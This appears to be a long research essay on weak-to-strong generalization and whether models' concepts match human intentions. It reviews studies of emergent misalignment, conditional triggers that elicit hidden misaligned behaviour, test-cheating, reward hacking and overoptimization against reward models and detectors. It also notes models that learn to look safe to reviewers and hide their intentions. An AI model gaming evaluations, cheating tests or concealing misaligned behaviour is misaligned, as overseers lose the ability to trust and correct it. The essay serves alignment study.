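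Natural latents would solve part of the problem by guaranteeing that the system's model contains something that corresponds to a human concept, but not if the concept comes from a mistaken theory. A medieval physician who wanted to keep a patient's four humors in balance cared about something that doesn't exist, so a better model of medicine would contain nothing that matches it. A system meant to help him would have to infer that he really cared about the patient's health. Some of the concepts people now use to judge AI systems could also turn out to refer to nothing real.

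### Evidence of convergence

Wentworth and Lorell infer from how few examples babies need to learn a new word that babies must mostly work out the possible meanings before hearing it. Similarly, the hope is that weak labels only have to pick out a concept the student already has. As evidence from neural networks, Wentworth and Lorell cite the large amount of interpretable structure in them, the success of merging separately trained models, and the Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared representation of reality.

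The evidence that Chan and colleagues collect is more mixed. Different image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But a 2014 study of convergent learning also found features that appeared in one network but not in others, and a 2019 study found that separate training runs of BERT generalized differently. In a later study of small mathematical tasks, networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations. Results from animals are also mixed. Neurons that respond only to stimuli at a particular orientation occur in flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques, but their arrangement in the brain varies between species.

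Two networks can also agree on every ordinary case and still have different concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of image classifiers, which nearly always agree with people about photographs of apples. But an attacker can add faint noise to such a photograph that makes the classifier confidently label it a toaster. Fort and others made classifiers much more robust by training them on several resolutions of each image at once. To get one of these classifiers to label a picture of a cloud as a mountain, an attacker had to add a dark outline and turn the white areas into snow, which also made the picture look more like a mountain to people.

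The post compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both had to swim fast and both had a spine. Squid live in the same sea but have no spine, and their shape is very different. Similarly, learners may share concepts when they have similar data, goals and architectures, and stop sharing them when one of these changes. For the classifiers, a more human concept of a mountain depended on a design choice about resolution.

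Nearly all the evidence for convergence comes from learners with a lot in common, so this weaker hypothesis explains most of it at least as well as Wentworth's does. But the weaker hypothesis gives less support to the fourth premise. Today's language models learn from human text with fairly similar methods, and a model trained mainly through years of reinforcement learning might not share their concepts. One reader argued in a reply to the post that the most important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, apply to every learner. If so, models trained in different ways should still converge. Experiments could test this by varying the data, the architecture and the goal separately, and checking which human concepts a linear probe can still find.

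### Pretraining leakage

Similar data is a particular problem for the weak-to-strong experiments. The students may have done well because they had already seen people do the tasks, a possibility Burns and colleagues call "pretraining leakage". Human writing is full of people judging actions, answering questions and explaining their reasons, which is a kind of supervision. Even for chess, the pretraining data contained games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the students had seen strong play before any weak supervisor labeled a puzzle. Human writing might contain no examples of a superhuman model's most valuable knowledge, which could make that knowledge harder to elicit.

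The experiment on photographs described in the first section avoids this problem. The students were DINO networks, which are pretrained on images without labels. The researchers left each network's weights unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations, using AlexNet's guesses for 40,000 photographs as labels. The better student still reached 64.2%, between AlexNet's 56.6% and a ceiling of 74.9%.

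This is good evidence that a network can develop something close to human categories from images alone, but it is less informative about concepts that can't be seen in a picture. People also took the photographs, and they usually photograph things they have a word for. Because the network's weights were fixed, the student probably could not express many of AlexNet's mistakes, as in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues. That would have helped the student even if its categories only roughly matched people's.

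Burns and colleagues also tested whether models extend a task from easy cases to hard ones, which bears on the fourth premise. They finetuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models did well on the test puzzles as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did about as well as they had without finetuning, or slightly worse. Label errors can't explain this, because the solutions were all correct. Results were better on language tasks, where large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the full test set, though including harder examples generally helped.

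AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, is a more relevant example because it became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without human games. Chan and colleagues cite it as a system in which researchers have found human chess concepts. So a superhuman system can share human concepts without learning them from people. However, these concepts help to win at chess, so the finding doesn't show that a stronger model would share a concept such as honesty, which chess doesn't require.

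### Whether "safe" and "honest" are like "tree"

The researcher known as Davidad once took AlphaZero as strong evidence that a system can be strategically capable without being moral. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), he says he now thinks this is unlikely in practice, because the most efficient way for a system to become strategically capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. He believes that sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models acquired a natural abstraction of good that goes beyond copying human values.

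His opponent in the dialogue argues that neither people nor language models have found any such abstraction, because the models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt and human morality fails badly outside familiar situations. When Davidad said that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks, his opponent immediately disagreed. People who disagree about whether something is a tree can go and look at it, but it is much less clear what would settle this dispute.

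Davidad accepts that language models still often try to deceive their users. He compares them to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in an exam. He says that question-and-answer tests can't measure the abstraction he has in mind, and that talking to language models about it restored his confidence that it exists. These conversations are weak evidence, because a model that had learned what people find morally impressive would make a similar impression.

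The definition of a natural latent lets us compare these concepts more precisely. A botanist can identify an oak from its leaves or its bark, and knowing that the tree is an oak explains much of the correlation between the two. "Oak" is therefore roughly a natural latent over the parts of the tree.

If a speaker tells the truth at about the same rate on every subject, people can estimate that rate from any large batch of statements, just as they can estimate a coin's bias from many flips. But if the speaker lies only when nobody can check, the statements people can check give no information about how often the others are true. Honesty then fails the redundancy condition, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the uncheckable statements, where people most need one. A capable model might well represent this speaker's habits accurately, but labels on checkable statements would not distinguish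 "honest" from "honest when someone can check".

Security is a harder case because a single line in a million-line program may let an attacker in, and the other lines may give no sign of it. In that case, "secure" is not a natural latent over the parts of the program. A model could still learn the concept, because people write a great deal about security and the concept would be useful to a system that attacks or defends programs. But then we would expect the model to learn it because of its data and goals, and those may be different in future models.

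Whether a stronger model would share the human concept of safety depends on the part of the concept. Injury and poisoning have effects that would be useful for many learners to track, but how much risk counts as important depends on people. A model can learn where people draw that line by predicting what they would call safe, but that prediction is also the rival to the intended concept, and a supervisor's labels favor it.

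## When the model's concept is not what people meant

Suppose that weak labels select a concept the student already has, and that the student applies it more reliably than its supervisor could. That only helps if it is the concept people had in mind. It might not be, for any of four reasons:

- **A near neighbor:** the labels select a similar concept, such as "looks safe to a reviewer" in place of "safe".
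- **A hidden difference:** the concept matches people's intentions on every case anyone has examined, but not on new ones.
- **An unsettled intention:** people disagree about what they want, or haven't decided, so there is no single concept to select.
- **A breakdown under optimization:** the concept is right on ordinary inputs but wrong on the unusual ones that a second model finds when developers train it to score well.

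### "Looks safe" in place of "safe"

Suppose a company's reviewers label 10,000 programs and mistakenly pass 300 that contain a subtle flaw. As in the earlier cases of supervisor imitation, a student fits these labels better by learning "looks safe to a reviewer" than by learning "safe". The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as the usual result of optimizing an imperfect reward, where the model rarely fails outright but learns to look good under evaluation.

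Developers can catch the problem if experts can judge the programs given enough time. The flawed programs make up 3% of the set, so a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. An expert who spent a week on each sampled program would need about two years, but she would probably find a program that the student wrongly passes.

### A program nobody can read

Now suppose the developers pay for perfect labels, using only programs of up to 1,000 lines, which are short enough for experts to trace everything each one can do. They want the student to learn the concept "running this program does nothing its user would object to". A different concept, "no part of this program contains a known kind of flaw", gives the same label for every program in the set, because these short programs cause harm only through a flawed part.

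The developers then give the student a program with a million lines. One part writes customers' names to a log so that engineers can trace errors. Another part displays recent log entries on the service's public status page. Each part does what its documentation describes, but together they publish the customers' names. A student that looks for flawed parts will call the program safe. Nobody understands the whole program, but anyone who did would call it unsafe.

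More labels of the same kind would not have prevented this. In the earlier Bayesian example, each label favored the rival concept, but here both concepts predict every label equally well, so the labels don't change the odds set by pretraining. An audit wouldn't help either. If experts checked 10,000 more short programs and found no mistakes, the developers could be 95% confident that the student errs on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 programs of that kind, but they could not apply that figure to programs a thousand times as long.

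In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a similar problem, "generalization without room for mistakes", which he considers the most fundamental one in controlling what AI systems are motivated to do. Developers need an AI to reject catastrophic options that are too dangerous to test it on. He proposes that they first get the AI to follow instructions where mistakes are harmless, and make sure it isn't faking good behavior there. They would then study how its behavior generalizes until they could justifiably trust it in dangerous situations. Finally, they would need to give it instructions that rule out harmful behavior in those situations. He considers all of these steps deeply challenging except the last.

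In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (2025) argues that developers had not yet faced the hardest version of the problem in late 2025. He writes that people could still understand what models were doing by reading transcripts, with some help from other models when the transcripts were long, so developers could find bad behavior and train it away. They can't do this once the problems are too subtle for them to notice. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike likewise describes work on models that aren't really superhuman as alignment on "easy mode".

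The model's concept may not have to match the human one exactly. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith points out that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough for practical use. This argument is reasonable when errors are rare and nobody is looking for them, but it is less convincing for the million-line program, where one undetected error could expose every customer.

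### Emergent misalignment

The rival concept in the program example was invented, but a real experiment shows that narrow training can select a concept much broader than anyone intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. In conversations unrelated to code, the finetuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This was the first known case of the emergent misalignment mentioned earlier.

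*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment. The insecure code evidently caused it only when the code suggested that the assistant meant harm.

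In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment by finetuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the correct answers did not. After training on incorrect answers about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

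The effect also appeared when o3-mini, a reasoning model, received only a score for each answer, with higher scores for wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training drew on something the model already represented.

To find out what, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and compared the activity of its 2.1 million features before and after finetuning. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, then added each one to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. Several of the other strong features concerned sarcasm.

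Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is likely to write insecure code, so making the model more like that character improves its fit to the training data. But the character also does many other things. In terms of the Bayesian example, "a malicious character" and "a normal assistant that writes insecure code" fit the data about equally well, and the first may have the higher prior probability.

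Later work supports the idea that the concept exists before the narrow training:

- In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and linked them to web texts about villains and domination. Steering along single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.
- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before anyone has trained a misaligned model.
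- In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on test questions before narrow training to predict how aligned its answers would be afterward.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalization as contested and cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment vary substantially depending on the judge and threshold used.

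### What reversed it, and what stayed behind

A little more training seemed to reverse the misalignment. Wang and colleagues finetuned the model they had trained on insecure code on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Finetuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, however, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

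Part of this kind of recovery may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and then stayed aligned when they tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, so this doesn't refute the result for GPT-4o.

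Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string. Another version, trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, behaved well when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

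Training on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code helped more. Only 0.41% of answers to the coding prompt were then misaligned, but this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. In both experiments, a developer who used only the standard questions would have concluded that the model was fine.

### Context changes what training selects

The control in which users asked for insecure code shows that training on identical answers can teach a model different things. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method. They trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. Because the instruction already led the model to use Spanish,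 there was less pressure during training to change its general behavior.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, while the model still learned to write such code. It also reduced the misalignment caused by a dataset in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Those answers were harmless but had still caused some misalignment.

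But the concept may remain available under other prompts. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same "malicious" instruction, even a prompt like "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring out misaligned answers, though it had no such effect on the original model.

Changing a model's beliefs before training seems to prevent misalignment less well than changing the prompt during training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned, unless the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable. The researchers then tried to teach the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, using about 56,000 invented documents. The model came to endorse cheating and defended its view in debates. After the same training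 on the coding problems, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

The documents did work when they linked cheating to ethical views that the model hadn't previously associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. This matters for Hubinger's proposal to use broad generalization to developers' advantage. Developers would teach a model about a character with many good properties, then train on the properties that are easiest to check and hope the model acquires the rest. He cites an experiment in which this worked for a bad character. But if a good property conflicts with associations from pretraining, the model might describe the character perfectly without acquiring that property.

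Weak labels resemble the incorrect answers in these experiments in that a strong student may recognize many of them as wrong. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were incorrect in mixtures of health advice, and when 75% were incorrect for code. The supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments are often wrong at least a quarter of the time, but their labels are mostly short judgments and their errors are unintentional. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the finetuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. They nevertheless list weak supervision as one way the problem could arise in practice. Tracking the toxic persona feature might give early warning, since its activity rose when 5% of the data was incorrect, before any misaligned answers appeared.

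### When people haven't settled what they want

The examples so far assume that people agree about what they want, at least once they understand the case. But human preferences are "not a single deterministic function", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and sometimes they don't fit on a single scale.

Suppose a coding agent finds a security flaw in a user's program. It could fix the flaw, ask permission first, or report the flaw and leave the code alone. Reviewers fall into three equal groups:

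| Reviewers | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Fix | Ask | Report |
| Group B | Ask | Report | Fix |
| Group C | Report | Fix | Ask |

Two-thirds of the reviewers prefer fixing to asking, two-thirds prefer asking to reporting, and two-thirds prefer reporting to fixing. A reward model that gives each option one score can't reproduce all three majorities. If it is trained on equal numbers of each comparison, its best fit gives all the options the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every choice. No reviewer is indifferent, even though an even split normally suggests that the options are about equally good.

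Even if a more capable student knew more about security and could predict what each group would say, somebody would still have to decide whose view counts, or how to combine the views. The student might hide the need for that decision by answering confidently, as the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested did with political opinions.

People may also have no view yet on some questions, such as whether an AI system should be able to refuse an update that would change its values, which few have considered. A student that extends people's existing judgments to such a case may choose one of several reasonable answers. People could later endorse that answer partly because the system had already acted on it, so their approval would be weak evidence that they originally meant it.

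### Why a high PGR doesn't reveal these problems

For most language tasks, researchers calculate PGR using human judgments as the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also repeatedly checked their methods against such answers during development, though they held out their largest model and about half the language tasks. A student that agrees with people on every question they have considered would score well, whether or not it matches their intentions about a program they can't read.

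A student can get a lower PGR by giving more correct answers. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 90% and the student 88%, which gives a PGR of 0.93. Suppose also that 5% of the benchmark's answers are wrong because people share a misconception, and that the student repeats these errors. A second student that differed only in answering those questions correctly would score 83%, for a PGR of 0.77. Similarly, when people disagree, a benchmark that records only the majority's verdict treats it as the truth, so a student that learns to predict the majority looks ideal.

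Testing on a different kind of data would expose some hidden differences. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) evaluates weak-to-strong reward models when the preference data changes. Its ceiling model still trains on gold labels, which in this kind of reward modeling come from human preferences. Such a test can show that a student's concept fails to transfer between areas people can judge, but not what happens in areas they can't. Chess is a partial exception because its rules determine who wins regardless of what people think, but safety has no comparable rule.

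### Optimizing against the concept

A concept can also be right on nearly everything a model would normally produce and still be dangerous to use as a reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
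| Mediocre answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would do well in an ordinary test. Suppose a developer generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. With a single output, the average quality is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84, because the developer usually keeps the good answer. With 100, the exploit appears among the outputs 87% of the time and is kept whenever it appears, so the average falls to 0.47.

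The same rise and fall occurs with language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model against the proxies. The language model's score from the proxy kept rising, while its score from the original reward model rose and then fell.

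They measured optimization by KL divergence, which is how far the model's outputs have moved from what it originally produced. For picking the best of n outputs, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that

true score = d·(α − β·d)

where α is how quickly optimization helps at first and β is how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, to take invented values, the score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. That corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 outputs. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, but the true score again rose and then fell.

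Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

expected true gain = proxy gain × V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

where the V's are variances. With a quarter as much variance in the noise as in the true score, developers would get 80% of the gain the proxy promised. They would be disappointed, but more optimization would never make the output worse. Since it did get worse, the proxies must have had errors of another kind, such as a few outputs they badly overrated.

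Larger proxies and more data both helped. But in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that the benefit of more data grows very slowly. In their theoretical model,

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If 2pM is 1,000 and K isn't the limiting factor, the gain is at most 3.7σ. With 1,000 times as much data, the maximum gain rises to only 5.3σ. Developers should therefore increase K only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

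This limit may still apply to weak-to-strong generalization, although the theory behind the limit assumes that comparisons are the only source of information about the rewards, and a pretrained student is supposed to have some already. In experiments with pretrained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, the same formula fitted the results very well. These proxies learned from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the researchers added random errors to its labels. A weak supervisor's errors are often systematic, so a reward model trained on them could break down sooner.

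The usual remedy is to collect new labels for the optimized model's outputs. This works as long as people can judge those outputs. If the model has learned to write programs whose flaws nobody can find, the labelers will approve those programs too.

### The dispute over understanding human values

Long before language models could discuss ethics, researchers worried that nobody could specify human values precisely enough for a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stressed that these values are complex. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had made this worry much less serious. If a developer describes an outcome, GPT-4 can usually predict whether people would consider it good.

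Barnett distinguishes this from merely understanding human values. A system that understands them could lie about them or refuse to answer, so developers might not be able to use that understanding. GPT-4 does answer, and he thinks its answers approximate human judgment fairly well. He expected that systems would soon identify valuable outcomes about as reliably as people do.

People who defend MIRI's position reply that a superintelligent system would certainly understand what people want, and that the main fear was always that it might not care. Barnett agrees that MIRI never thought understanding alone would be enough. But he maintains that its researchers also said a usable description of human values would be hard to obtain, and that obtaining one has turned out to be easier than they expected.

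Part of the disagreement arises because "human values" can mean either what people say when asked about particular situations or what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. GPT-4's answers are good evidence about the first. Nobody has an answer key for the second, and people may not have settled what the answers are.

Barnett's argument supports the first two premises of the weak-to-strong argument, that the model has something like the intended concept and that people can reach it easily, but gives much less support to the fifth. A system that grades ordinary outcomes as well as a person would probably also share a person's blind spots, and an optimizer could exploit them. One of Barnett's critics agreed that GPT-4's judgment was "pretty good" but thought the standard for a safe outcome was much higher.

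The emergent misalignment results support the critics' distinction between knowing and caring. One of Wang and colleagues' misaligned models described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona. It could evidently still tell bad behavior from good, but it behaved badly anyway.

### Whether a modest concept is enough

Burns and colleagues' plan doesn't need a complete account of human values. It might be enough to elicit something narrower, such as whether a program has a backdoor or whether an assistant has followed its instructions. Carlsmith's approach also relies on the model following instructions, and he thinks it may be comparatively easy to write instructions that rule out the relevant bad behavior.

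A narrower concept helps when people disagree. Reviewers who can't agree on what an agent should do about a security flaw may still agree that the flaw exists. But people can't check a million-line program for backdoors any more reliably than they can check it for safety in general. Optimization also remains a problem, because a coding agent needs to find only one blind spot in a backdoor detector to exploit it. A narrower concept also leaves out harms that nobody anticipated. For example, a program might publish customers' names even though it contains no backdoor and follows every instruction it received.

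### Whether the first model can be only slightly superhuman

Another reply is that the first model needs to be only moderately superhuman, since its job is to help align the next one. It would work on problems not far beyond those people can check, so its concepts would have less room to diverge from theirs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives this some support. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong objective ends in catastrophe, while simple or random behavior would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, but developers would have to know what that amount is.

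Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best true score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The larger model didn't exploit the proxy noticeably more than the smaller one did. Both models were far below human ability, though, so they could hardly have found exploits that a person wouldn't understand.

Hubinger supports using models to do alignment research, but he thinks people still need to work on the hard problems. Developers have to align the automated researcher first, which may require solving some of those problems. They also need to understand the problems well enough to judge its work, and it may run out of time if companies are racing each other. A hidden difference between the model's concept and what people meant would matter most in this kind of research.

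He also expects more capable models to have different kinds of bad character. A weak model can imitate a villainous AI from fiction, which is easy to recognize, but a stronger one could imitate what it thinks a real misaligned superintelligence would do, including hiding its intentions. Tests on slightly weaker models might therefore miss the character that matters in the next model.

### Checking several concepts against each other

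Developers could also elicit several related concepts, as Burns and colleagues suggest, and investigate whenever they disagree. Almost all of the protection depends on the resulting detectors making different mistakes. Suppose that four detectors each miss 1% of dangerous programs. If their errors are independent, all four will miss about 1 in 100 million dangerous programs. If half of each detector's errors have a common cause, all four will miss about 1 in 200.

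Some evidence suggests that different concepts catch different problems. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate about facts, while steering it with one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy. A check for honesty might miss the first problem and a check for legality might miss the second, so using both would be better than using either alone. Aouad and colleagues also cite earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced overoptimization.

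The concepts would still come from the same pretrained model, and probably from the same group of labelers. If every label reflects what reviewers can see, "honest", "safe" and "secure" could all come to mean roughly "looks fine to a reviewer", and the detectors for them would then agree about the million-line program. Training the detectors from different models on labels from different people should make their errors less similar. Developers could then measure how often the detectors fail together on programs that experts can read, but not on programs that nobody can read.
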